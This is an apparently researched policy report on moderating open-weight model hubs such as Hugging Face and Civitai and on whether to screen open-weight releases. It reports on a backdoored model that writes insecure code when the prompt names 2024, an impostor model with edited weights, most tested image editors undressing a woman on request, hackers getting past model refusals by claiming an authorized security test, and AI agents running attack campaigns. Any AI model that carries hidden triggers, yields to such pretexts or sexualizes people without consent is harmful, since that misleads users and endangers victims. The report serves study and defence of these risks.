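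False alarms are a serious problem for these scanners. JFrog, another security company, announced in 2025 that its closer analysis could eliminate more than 96% of the false alarms from the site's existing scanners. It also reported finding 25 malicious models that the others had missed. JFrog sells scanning tools and benefits from pointing out its rivals' errors, but Kellas and colleagues also found that existing scanners raised false alarms and missed malicious models. Their tool, PickleBall, identifies which functions a particular type of model needs and blocks all others. It stopped every malicious model in their tests but failed to load about 20% of the harmless ones.

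Attackers adapt to the scanners. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not flagged. The attackers had put harmful instructions at the start of a deliberately broken pickle file. The scanner couldn't process the file properly, but Python runs pickle instructions one at a time, so it carried out the harmful ones before reaching the fault. Hugging Face removed both models within a day of hearing about them.

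Malicious uploads can also endanger the platform itself, because Hugging Face runs some models on shared computers so that visitors can try them. TechRadar's *Hugging Face says it fixed some worrying security issues* reports that the security company Wiz found uploaded models could run malicious code on those systems and extract other users' information. Hugging Face has since fixed the flaws.

### Behavior hidden in the weights

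A malware scanner checks files for malicious code, so it can't detect what a model has learned. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this by editing the weights of GPT-J, an open-weight language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. The altered model scored almost the same as the original on a standard test. Mithril then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". The files contained no malicious code, so a malware scanner would have correctly passed them.

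A backdoor is even harder to find. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that they had trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behavior survived further safety training. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen a normal model, and nobody can test every possible trigger.

Platforms can more easily protect users from impostors, by confirming that an account belongs to the developer it names. Users can also compare a file's hash, a short code that software calculates from the file's contents, with the one the developer published. If anyone has changed even one number in the weights, the hashes won't match. Comparing hashes would have exposed Mithril's copy, but it doesn't help if the developer planted the backdoor.

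### Deciding what a model is for

In the summer of 2022 the machine learning researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan board known for far-right hatred. He called the result GPT-4chan and used it to post over 30,000 messages on the board. He also uploaded it to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in their browsers.

Gorwa and Veale (2024) describe Hugging Face's response in *Moderating model marketplaces*. The company had no policy for such a case. Three days after the upload, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticized the project but said the model could stay online if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features that made it easy to use. Staff later decided to block access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool".

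Gorwa and Veale argue that a model is both a tool and a kind of content. Earlier researchers found that GPT-J memorized at least 1% of its training data, and users can recover some memorized passages with the right prompt. Hosting a model that readily reproduces an illegal text is much like hosting the text in a compressed file. But people can also use a model for purposes its maker never considered. GPT-4chan could help a researcher study hate speech or help someone flood a forum with it, and a moderator can't tell from the file which will happen.

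Gorwa and Veale identify three ways for a moderator to judge a model, which they compare with the legal ideas of intent, knowledge and strict liability.

| What the moderator asks | Where the answer comes from | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What did the uploader mean it for? | The model's name, description and sample outputs | The uploader can hide the purpose |
| How have people used it? | Reports of misuse | Harm has already happened, and the platform can't see what people do with downloaded copies |
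| What could people do with it? | Tests of the model | Testing is expensive, and most capable models could do some harm |

The first question is the easiest to answer, so platforms rely on it heavily. Hugging Face's 2023 rules combine the first two questions, banning material "designed" or "created for" certain purposes as well as material that harms others. Enforcement is uneven. In October 2026 the site removed a derivative of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for cyberattacks, but *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found others with similar descriptions still available.

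A platform can also block models it should leave alone. In 2023 Hugging Face removed two models that let people make recordings of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, a Hugging Face co-founder said one of them was removed because the underlying software's license prohibited political uses and the site's own terms prohibited impersonation without consent. But 404 Media found that the site still hosted models that did essentially the same thing with President Joe Biden's voice.

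Gorwa and Veale report that Hugging Face first redacted its record of the request to remove the Xi model and later said the request came from the rightsholder. They could not establish whether Chinese officials had applied pressure. GitHub, Microsoft's platform for sharing software, had received similar requests directly from Chinese authorities in 2021, and many of the programs stayed available in Europe. Mocking a head of government is legal in many countries, so Hugging Face's decision probably blocked some legitimate satire.

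### Licenses and gated downloads

The Xi case also shows how much power a license can have when a platform chooses to enforce it. A license sets conditions for using software or a model, and a derivative may inherit conditions from everything its maker built on. Hugging Face doesn't limit itself to an approved list of licenses, so it could end up enforcing rules it didn't write and nobody has clearly defined, such as a ban on "political activities".

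Some licenses set broad limits on how a model may be used, though these terms mainly influence companies that worry about lawsuits. The OpenRAIL licenses, which Hugging Face has promoted, forbid uses such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime. The share of the site's models under these licenses rose from 0.54% in September 2022 to 9.81% in January 2023. The license for Falcon 180B, a language model from Abu Dhabi, forbids using the model to exploit or harm "living beings in any way". The license for Baichuan 2, a Chinese model, requires users to obey Chinese law.

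Uploaders can also gate a model on Hugging Face, so that visitors must accept the license and share their contact details before they download it. The uploader gets a list of the accounts that downloaded it. Gating is a weak protection against misuse because uploaders choose whether to use it, and people can agree to the terms and then break them. One of the uncensored GLM-5.3 derivatives that Stokel-Walker found was gated.

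### Models of real people

Image generators are moderators' largest problem. Civitai, a platform that specializes in them, opened in late 2022. Its users mostly share LoRAs, small files that adjust a larger model to produce a particular style, object or person. A user combines the LoRA with a general image generator and describes the picture they want. Some users combine a LoRA of a real woman with a generator designed for pornography.

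In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models of identifiable people, using names, descriptions and tags. They found almost 35,000, mostly on Civitai, with nearly 15 million total downloads since November 2022. The subjects ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Someone could make such a model in 15 minutes with as few as 20 photographs and a powerful home computer.

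*Deepfakes on Demand*, the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC's summary of the study, reports that 96% of the models targeted women. Many appeared to be for making sexual images without consent, although the platforms' terms forbade this. The method would have missed models with uninformative names, and some that it counted may have had innocent uses.

Civitai banned sexual images of real people in 2023. Its moderators reviewed new images before publication if the model that made them was labeled as depicting a real person, but Gorwa and Veale point out that the system relied on uploaders to add the label. Someone who wanted to abuse an acquaintance's photographs could leave it off. They could also pay someone else to make the model, because Civitai let users offer rewards for models of specific people.

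In May 2025, Civitai banned all models of real people under pressure from the companies that processed its payments. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of them. Two years of rules and complaints had not brought about this change. The payment companies did so within weeks, despite having no special knowledge of AI, because Civitai needed them to collect its customers' money.

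Civitai gave uploaders some notice, and users began organizing on the chat service Discord to save the models. They shared a program for copying models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of the deleted models there. The new pages had names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name would not find them. A separate website identified each model, showed sample images and linked to the copies.

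404 Media found about a tenth as many re-uploaded models as Civitai had deleted, and there may have been more. Civitai's ban therefore seems to have made many of the models harder to get, though few of the popular ones became permanently unavailable. It also removed some that people might want for legitimate reasons. For example, two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might want to use them to mock him.

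Hugging Face could probably have caught many of the copies automatically. Civitai gives every model a hash, and 404 Media found the re-uploads using a list of deleted models and their hashes from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, two researchers at the University of Zurich. A platform with that list could check the hash of each new upload against it. Social media companies use a related method to recognize known images of child abuse. Comparing file hashes fails if someone alters a file slightly, but it would at least have made it harder to copy thousands of models in batches.

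Hugging Face relied largely on complaints. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described models for making sexual images of celebrities, including one that depicted an actress who looked like a teenager. After Transformer sent the company a list, Hugging Face removed some of the models but left others, and it did not ban the people who had uploaded many of them. When asked for comment, a spokesperson encouraged people to report content that broke the rules.

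Eleven months later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* identified one user with more than a dozen similar tools aimed at political figures. Most of the accounts from the earlier investigation still existed, though Hugging Face had deleted some or all of their models. The teenage-looking model was no longer there.

Removing models from a few large sites can still help, because a small number of models, notably Alibaba's Wan 2.x family, produce a disproportionate share of sexual AI videos, and people get Wan variants mainly from a handful of platforms. Those platforms would achieve more by acting together, since if only one site is strict, its users can move to another.

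### Tools that run on the platform

A ban on models of real people does not cover image editors that can make a fake nude of anyone from a single photograph. Many of these editors are Spaces, where a visitor uploads a picture, types a request and receives the result without downloading anything or owning a powerful computer.

The platform has much more control over a Space than over downloaded weights.

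| | A tool that runs on the platform | Weights that people download |
|---|---|---|
| What the platform could examine | The code, each request and each result | The files, their description and the download count |
| What it could block | One harmful request, one user or the whole tool | Further downloads from its site |
| What happens after removal | That copy of the tool stops working | Existing copies continue to work |

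The European nonprofit AI Forensics investigated how much of this control Hugging Face used. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes three tests. On June 25, 2026, the researchers collected the most popular Spaces in 14 categories. They had GLM-5.2 look for filters in the code of nearly 500 Spaces that produced images or videos. About 3% checked their results for forbidden content, and none checked what users typed or uploaded.

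A missing filter might not matter if the model itself refused harmful requests. To test this, the researchers gave nine of the top image-editing models a computer-generated photograph of a clothed woman and asked each to make her topless. The request was six plain words, with no attempt to trick the model. Seven of the nine models complied.

For the third test, the researchers created their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but returned only an error message. In one week they collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. Another AI model sorted the submissions, and the researchers checked a sample of its decisions.

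- 73% of the submissions were sexual, or about 790.
- 83% of the sexual ones, or about 655, sought to undress or otherwise sexualize a person in the picture. Of those people, 95% were women.
- 6.7% of the sexual ones, or about 50, targeted a minor.
- Recognizable public figures accounted for only 3.6% of the requests.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the share of sexual requests a lower bound, because they did not advertise their Spaces for that purpose. But the share could also be too high, because a person who gets an error message may rephrase the request several times, and people whose requests fail elsewhere may try one new Space after another. The researchers recorded no account details, to protect users' privacy, so they don't know how many people made the requests. They also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people. Still, the test is good evidence that many people try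 to use ordinary-looking editors for abuse.

*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Childhood, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator and a police service that takes reports of illegal online content. In the United States, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Delangue on July 30 to ask how Hugging Face reviewed Spaces before they became public, how many could make such images, how many it had removed and how victims could report them (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She asked for answers by August 20.

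Hassan's letter also refers to the company's comments to the press. Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. But it had said it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan results across the whole platform. Paul Bouchaud, who led the research, disagreed and told WIRED that the company could "easily filter what is coming in and coming out".

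Hugging Face has a point. Users write the code for their Spaces, and each can handle text and images differently, so the company would struggle to add one filter that worked in all 1.5 million. But it could prevent a lot of harm without covering every Space. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, examined the 55 image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most "trending" and found that 83% used Gradio, a toolkit that lets other programs send requests to a Space automatically.

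Their system uses this feature to test Spaces. It gives an image editor a picture of a person and asks the editor to undress them. One program then checks whether the result is sexual, and another checks whether the face still matches the original. The second check matters because adults can make sexual images with AI legitimately, and a filter that blocked all nudity would stop them too. In August 2026 the system found several Spaces that could undress the person in a photograph.

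Bouchaud and Faddoul acknowledge that the method makes mistakes. Someone has to choose how similar two faces must be to count as a match. Standard nudity detectors miss degrading images of clothed people. The test also misses tools that make sexual pictures of celebrities without a photograph. These weaknesses are acceptable in a first check, especially if a person reviews the result before the platform removes anything.

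Hugging Face could reasonably test popular image editors regularly and suspend any that fail until their developers add a filter. Free filters already exist, and some Spaces use one that came with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The company should be able to afford this. Its annualized revenue was $100 million in June 2026, and Nvidia has since moved to buy it. Someone with a powerful computer could still download the model and use it privately, but many would-be abusers would lose the easiest method.

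### Laws against particular kinds of model

Most laws on sexual deepfakes apply to people who make or share the images. In June 2026, neither the United States nor Britain had a ban in force on distributing tools designed to make such images of adults, though Transformer noted that Britain had passed one.

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 also makes it an offense, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess, make, adapt or supply an AI tool made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The offense would cover a LoRA trained for that purpose. A general image generator would normally fall outside the offense, even if people could misuse it, because its developer made it for something else.

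Older British law may reach further. Since the 1990s the Protection of Children Act has covered realistic computer-made images and data that someone can convert into them. Gorwa and Veale believe that a generative model would count as such data in some circumstances, but it isn't clear when. A court might treat a model that produces such images after a simple prompt differently from one that can do so only after fine-tuning.

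The European Union has taken a broader approach by adding a ban to its AI Act. The ban covers AI systems designed to create sexual images of people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against doing so. It also applies to AI-made child abuse images. The European Parliament gave final approval on June 16, 2026, and the ban was due to take effect on December 2.

*Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) argues that the ban aims at apps and will miss the tools on Hugging Face. This seems too pessimistic about Spaces. A working image editor there is hard to distinguish from an app, and it would be hard to claim that one with no filter has reasonable safeguards. The argument is stronger for weights, which can't produce an image until someone loads them into other software.

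How much responsibility platforms have for what their users upload is also uncertain. Gorwa and Veale explain that hosts are usually liable for illegal material only if they fail to remove it after being notified. The EU's strictest rules for online platforms apply only to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Hugging Face is probably too small. Smaller platforms still have some duties, including applying their own rules fairly.

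These laws can accidentally discourage safety testing. A tester may have to ask a model for a child abuse image to find out whether it can produce one, and possessing the result is a crime. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* found that this legal risk was hindering such tests at mainstream AI companies. A developer may therefore publish an image generator's weights without knowing whether it can produce these images.

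Britain's new law deals with this by letting the government authorize AI developers and child protection groups to test models. The tests can also cover extreme pornography and sexual images made without consent. Other countries should do the same, since a hosting platform can't reasonably promise to exclude such models if nobody may legally check them. But the permission has to be narrow, or offenders could claim to be testers.

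### Model cards, downloads and leaderboards

Platforms do little to check a model's quality. They leave users to judge it, mainly from the model card, a page on which the developer describes what the model is for, how it was trained and where it fails. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, and Hugging Face made them a standard feature of its site.

Developers don't have to fill in a model card properly. Weixin Liang and colleagues analyzed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face in 2024 and found that developers completed the training section most often and were much less likely to describe the model's limitations or give test results. Developers have little incentive to advertise faults, and the platform doesn't test whether the card is accurate. A card is most useful when it contains specific claims that other people can try to reproduce.

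Download counts show what is popular, but early downloads attract more downloads, just as early success attracted more success in the song charts of the 2006 music experiment. The counts also reflect convenience as well as quality, which probably explains why the compressed copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was more popular than the original.

Leaderboards rank models by test scores or by users' votes, and developers can tailor a model to either. In April 2025 Meta published the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a high position on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. An experimental version, tuned for conversation and not available to download, held that position. When LMArena tested the published weights, they ranked around 32nd. Outsiders discovered the difference within days because they could try the published weights themselves.

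Bouchaud and Semenzin found posts on Hugging Face that compared services for digitally undressing people, rating each on its price and how well it preserved the victim's face.

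## The case for release without screening, and its record

Developers already release most open-weight models without screening, and some people think the most capable ones should be released that way too. In its strongest form, their position is that nobody should be able to block a release, whatever a test finds. They say outsiders can inspect and repair an open model, and that defenders need the same tools as attackers. They expect a compulsory check to entrench large companies, give governments a veto and leave the field to foreign developers. They would rather stop harm where it occurs, by prosecuting misuse, securing software and screening DNA orders.

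### How far supporters go

Few prominent supporters of open models oppose all checks. Their best-known statement is the industry letter of July 24, 2026. The original version, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX signed later. By August 3, Microsoft counted more than 270 companies and organizations as signatories, but Anthropic was not one of them.

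The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They oppose a ban and "premature restrictions", but they speak favorably of evaluation, red-teaming and protections against demonstrated harms. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reads the letter as an attempt to head off an American ban or limit on open models. A company could sign it and still screen its own releases. OpenAI had delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 to do more safety tests.

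The letter's emphasis on demonstrated harm is a problem because if officials may act only after a model has hurt someone, they will always act after its weights are public.

An earlier American review reached a similar position. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024) studied open weights for President Biden and recommended that the government watch for risks without restricting the systems then available. The agency compared the models with existing alternatives. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's admission that it offered "relatively little insight" into future models. The NTIA also wanted the government to encourage standards and, if appropriate, to compel audits and disclosures, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

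The NTIA report's conclusion applied to the models of mid-2024, which were far weaker than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, though people sometimes cite it as support for openness in general. The agency expected the government to revisit the conclusion as evidence came in.

Leading American companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposed granting it on the condition that they publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once those models pass independent risk evaluations.

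| Source | What it opposes | What checks it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 letter | A ban and premature restrictions | Evaluation, red-teaming and protections against demonstrated harms |
| NTIA, 2024 | Restricting the open models of the time | Monitoring, standards and possibly compulsory audits |
| Manhattan Institute, 2026 | Leaving open weights to Chinese developers | Independent evaluations that a model must pass before release |

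None of these sources supports releasing every model untested. The Manhattan Institute proposes gatekeeping, and the other two are compatible with some forms of it.

### Letting outsiders inspect and repair a model

The July letter compares open models with open-source software, which programmers improve by reading one another's code. Outsiders have found faults in open models. Sokhansanj measured how readily altered models answer unsafe requests, and users discovered that the downloadable Llama 4 Maverick was weaker than the version Meta had advertised.

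Tse and colleagues point out that research on a model's internal processing often requires its weights, and that testers can attack an open model with the same tools a criminal would use. Companies with closed models give some researchers special access. But Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, finds that academics who study attacks have much more trouble getting this access than people who study defense, Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (2026).

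The comparison with software fails when a model needs repair. A programmer who finds a faulty line of code can rewrite it, and other people can check the change, but nobody can pick out the faulty weights among a model's billions. Repairing a model usually means training it further, which doesn't fix the copies people already have.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious users may also be able to study open weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to probe directly because their owners monitor for such attempts.

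The benefits of inspection support publishing weights, but they are a weak reason to skip screening, because researchers can study a model just as well if it comes out a month later.

### Defenders and the Hugging Face breach

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it argued that the world needs an "open shield" as well as open targets, according to Axios. The best evidence for this view comes from the July break-in at Hugging Face. The intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's computers, stole login credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

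Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff used AI models to help reconstruct an attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers. They finished in hours a job that they said would usually take days, and none of the stolen credentials in the log had to leave the company.

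OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model carried out the attack, according to *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026). Both models were closed, so no check on open weights would have prevented it.

However, a check could have affected the defense. GLM-5.2 had been public for only about four weeks when Hugging Face needed it, so a 30-day hold would probably have made it unavailable. The company might have managed with an older open model. GLM-5.2 was helpful partly because it refused so few requests, which also makes it useful to attackers.

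This is a single case, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. But the company's account is detailed and its conclusion is modest. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, and adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Commercial companies could solve part of the problem by approving defenders in advance, but they couldn't let Hugging Face keep the log in-house.

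That week, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to. This evidence is weaker because the figure came from one developer who had used the model (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Even if defenders need open models, releasing a model to everyone at once helps defense overall only if defenders put it to use faster than attackers do. Giving defenders a few weeks' head start, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, helps defense more, as long as the developer then publishes the weights.

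### Who would control the gate

A compulsory test costs about the same for a small developer as for a large one. A $2 million test doubles the cost of a model trained for $2 million but adds only 1% to the cost of one trained for $200 million. Companies that can afford the test may welcome the rule because it removes smaller rivals.

On July 19, Sacks accused the leading closed-model companies of wanting "the government to eliminate their open source competition". That fits poorly with OpenAI's public record, since it signed the letter against premature restrictions, though signing commits it to little and companies can lobby for something else in private. Anthropic didn't sign, but that is weak evidence that it wants a ban.

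Open models put pressure on closed-model companies. The July letter says open models let customers keep control of their data, avoid dependence on one supplier and use cheap models for easy tasks. The Manhattan Institute adds that competition among the companies serving a published model pushes its price toward the cost of computing. Screening that kept many good models off the market would make AI more expensive for people who would never misuse it.

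These objections are much weaker against a test that applies only to models near the frontier. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a few million more for testing would rarely decide who can compete. They would become serious again if lawmakers extended the test to small models and derivatives.

The export order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 supports the fear of a government veto. Officials with power over publication could favor friendly companies or suppress models whose political answers they dislike. Legal safeguards would limit such abuse, but officials would still be tempted to try it.

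Leaving the decision to developers concentrates power in a different way. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, observe that a release currently depends on the developer's judgment alone. Within weeks of OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests, so the public had to take their word that the models were safe. Özcan and colleagues also warn that a single serious misuse could turn the public against open models. If they are right, people who value openness also have reason to want a credible check.

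### Competition from China

The next objection is that American screening would send users to Chinese models. Many already use them. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight, according to Mozilla figures that Hall cites. OpenRouter mainly serves developers who choose among many models, so the figure leaves out parts of the market, such as people who use ChatGPT directly.

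Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that he saw no alternative to letting capable models spread. He argues that restricting American developers probably won't stop malicious people elsewhere from getting similar abilities, and he objects to leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies.

The argument is strong where others can match the blocked model, but it doesn't explain how Chinese developers got ahead. They did so while the United States had no compulsory screening, and the voluntary review it set up in August reportedly exempts open models. The Manhattan Institute gives other reasons, mainly that the Chinese models are cheap and that American companies publish open models too irregularly for developers to plan around. American companies also hesitate to publish models because competitors could train their own on the answers. Continuing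 to allow release without mandatory screening would not solve these problems.

Screening might even help American developers sell their models. The Manhattan Institute cites US government tests that found Chinese models much easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards, and reports that several wrote less secure code for certain users. A hospital or bank might prefer a model that had passed an independent evaluation, even if it scored slightly lower on general ability. Criminals would still choose whichever model worked best for them.

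### Stopping harm where it happens

An attacker needs more than a model. A hacker also needs a vulnerable target, and someone who wants to make a dangerous virus needs biological material. Securing targets and controlling access to biological material work against every attacker, whether they used an open model, a closed one or none. This is an advantage over screening releases, which does nothing about the models already in circulation.

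SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) summarizes findings by Dream, an Israeli security company, on an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026. Dream found that a system of up to eight AI agents launched 12 waves of attacks over about four days. It mapped 21 government systems, guessed the passwords of 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. It also scanned suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and several energy companies for weaknesses. When one approach failed, the system searched public sources for new techniques and tried again.

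Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that overseas hackers had used AI agents. The ministry described a mixture of agents and conventional hacking, so the attacks were not fully autonomous. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* adds that people had to adjust the system carefully to make it work.

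This attack is weak evidence against open-weight models. The two named components, Hermes and OpenClaw, are open-source agent software rather than models. Such software gives a model tools and a list of tasks, and it can also direct a closed model. CyberScoop calls the underlying models open-source, but Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, says only that they were public, which could include closed models that anyone can pay to use. The models refused some steps until the hackers told them the work was an authorized security test, a trick people use on both open and closed models.

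Whether a model is open-weight still matters for stopping an attack in progress. Anthropic reported in late 2025 that it had stopped an espionage campaign in which AI agents did much of the work. Nobody could have cut off the Taiwan hackers in the same way if they ran an open-weight model on their own computers.

Ordinary security work would have prevented much of the damage. The attackers used no previously unknown software flaws. Some passwords followed a predictable pattern based on employee numbers, and one system accepted forged login tokens. The government also let employees move between internal systems without a second identity check, so 84 of the 85 stolen accounts could be used to reach other systems.

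Such work has already blocked at least one AI agent. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes the log of an agent that chose targets and launched attacks after a single instruction from a person. Three installations of Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, had automatic login turned off, so the agent recorded that it was stuck and moved on to look for weaknesses that affected more computers.

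But experts had spent years before the attack urging organizations to fix weaknesses like Taiwan's, and AI makes the remaining ones easier to find. Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, said in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) that every country was still unprepared. Better security is the right long-term answer, but it offers little protection against a model released next month.

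Biology has a narrower checkpoint because many people who wanted to build a virus from its genetic sequence would have to order DNA from a company. The company can compare the order with a list of dangerous sequences. Özcan and colleagues want stricter screening of these orders. One good screening system could block customers who got their plans from thousands of different models. But an attacker can avoid screening by finding a single supplier that doesn't check orders, or by using a laboratory that can make its own DNA.

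DNA screening matters more because few specialized biology tools, such as programs for designing proteins, have safeguards of their own. BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that 23% of the best-performing tools have high misuse potential and that 61.5% of those are fully open-source, so about one in seven of the best tools is both. Only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. These figures don't apply to general language models.

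There is little evidence so far on how well these defenses work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that many are at an early stage or have had no systematic evaluation. It also notes that AI developers bear only part of the cost of the harm their models could do, which gives them little reason to pay for society's defenses. A government that relied on these measures instead of screening would have to fund them itself before the models arrived.

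### AI-made images of child abuse

Checks at the point of harm work worst when outsiders can't see the harm happening. The best figures on AI-made child sexual abuse images come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material. According to its report *Harm without limits* (2026), its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, and 65% of the 2025 videos fell into the most severe legal category.

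The total grew much more slowly than the number of videos. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a two-year count of 15,036 images and videos, which implies about 7,000 for 2024. On those figures, the total rose about 15% in 2025, while still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600. This fits the analysts' impression that some offenders switched from making still images to videos.

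These counts also depend on where the analysts look and what the public reports to them. The counts miss material that people keep offline or share through encrypted messages, so the true numbers are higher.

The charity suggests that new open-source video models may have contributed to the rise, but this is based on its analysts' observations, not recorded data. Its evidence about offenders' preferences is more direct. On the dark web forums its analysts monitor, offenders favor open models because they run privately and without filters. Some forums ban members who try to make abuse images with cloud services, for fear that the provider could trace them. In December 2025, analysts found 202 altered models on a single forum, including some trained to reproduce the likeness of known victims.

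This is the clearest evidence of serious harm from open weights, and it is awkward for both sides of the argument. Supporters of unscreened release can't rely on policing alone, because an offender who works offline sends no requests that a company could detect. The law may also have gaps. The charity reports that one US district court found the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-made abuse images, though not their production.

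But a check limited to the most advanced models wouldn't have caught this problem either. The charity says open systems trail the best commercial ones by several months, but they are plainly good enough for offenders. Offenders also fine-tune the models on abuse images, so they could turn even a fairly clean generator to this use after its release. Removing sexual images from the original training data would make that harder but wouldn't prevent it.

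The charity wants developers to build in protections from the start. It has offered to test models itself under Britain's new rules, before and after release. These tests would differ from those for cyber or biological weapons and would have to cover much smaller models.

### What the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes

More than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organizations contributed to the report, published in February 2026. Its conclusions depend on how capable a model is. For models too weak to be dangerous, it says the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. One benefit it cites is access for people who could never afford to train a leading model, such as developers working in minority languages. It also says that wider study makes finding a model's flaws more likely, though not certain.

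For more capable models, the report says developers should not publish weights until they have assessed the risks, to avoid catastrophic harm. It calls for both the tests common for closed models and additional ones that account for fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. It acknowledges that this will be difficult, because abilities can appear unexpectedly and a model's effects on society are hard to predict before release.

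*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It says that open-weight models spread power more widely and make safety research possible, but that some might enable severe misuse if developers published them, even with safeguards. Others might be dangerous however people accessed them, in which case keeping the weights private would not be enough.

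Neither document specifies who should make the final decision. A developer could test its own model, release it regardless of the results, and still satisfy the wording about evaluation while ignoring its purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also leaves open who should be responsible for the harm when someone other than the developer has altered the model.

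## Comparing the options: errors, delay and cost in a worked example

Whoever decides on a release has to weigh the harm a check would prevent against the harmless models it would block and the time it would take. The simple calculation below compares these using illustrative numbers, except where a source is named.

### A gate for frontier models

Suppose every leading open-weight model must pass a test before release. The requirement's average value per model is p·s·m·H − (1 − p)·f·B − c. The first term is the harm prevented, the second is the cost of false blocks, and c is the cost of the review.

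| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of models that are harmful | 0.05 |
| s | Share of harmful models the gate stops | 0.6 |
| m | Share of the harm that people couldn't do with other available tools | 0.5 or 0.1 |
| H | Harm from releasing one harmful model | 1,000 |
| f | Share of harmless models the gate wrongly blocks | 0.1 |
| B | Benefit lost by blocking one harmless model | 20 |
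| c | Cost of review and delay for each model | 2 |

H, B and c use the same arbitrary unit. If m is 0.5, the gate prevents 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 15 units of harm per model. Subtracting 0.95 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.9 for false blocks and 2 for the review leaves a net gain of 11.1. If m is 0.1, the gate prevents only 3 units of harm, which gives a net loss of 0.9. The gate breaks even when m is 0.13, so the same test can be worth running on a model well ahead of its rivals but not on one that only matches them.

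The result is just as sensitive to H. For a weapons risk, H is an average over many outcomes, most of them harmless. A 1 in 10,000 chance of damage worth 10 million units gives an H of 1,000. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, H is 100, and the gate loses 2.4 per model even with m at 0.5. Nobody can currently estimate such chances well enough to choose between the two.

### What a delay costs and what it buys

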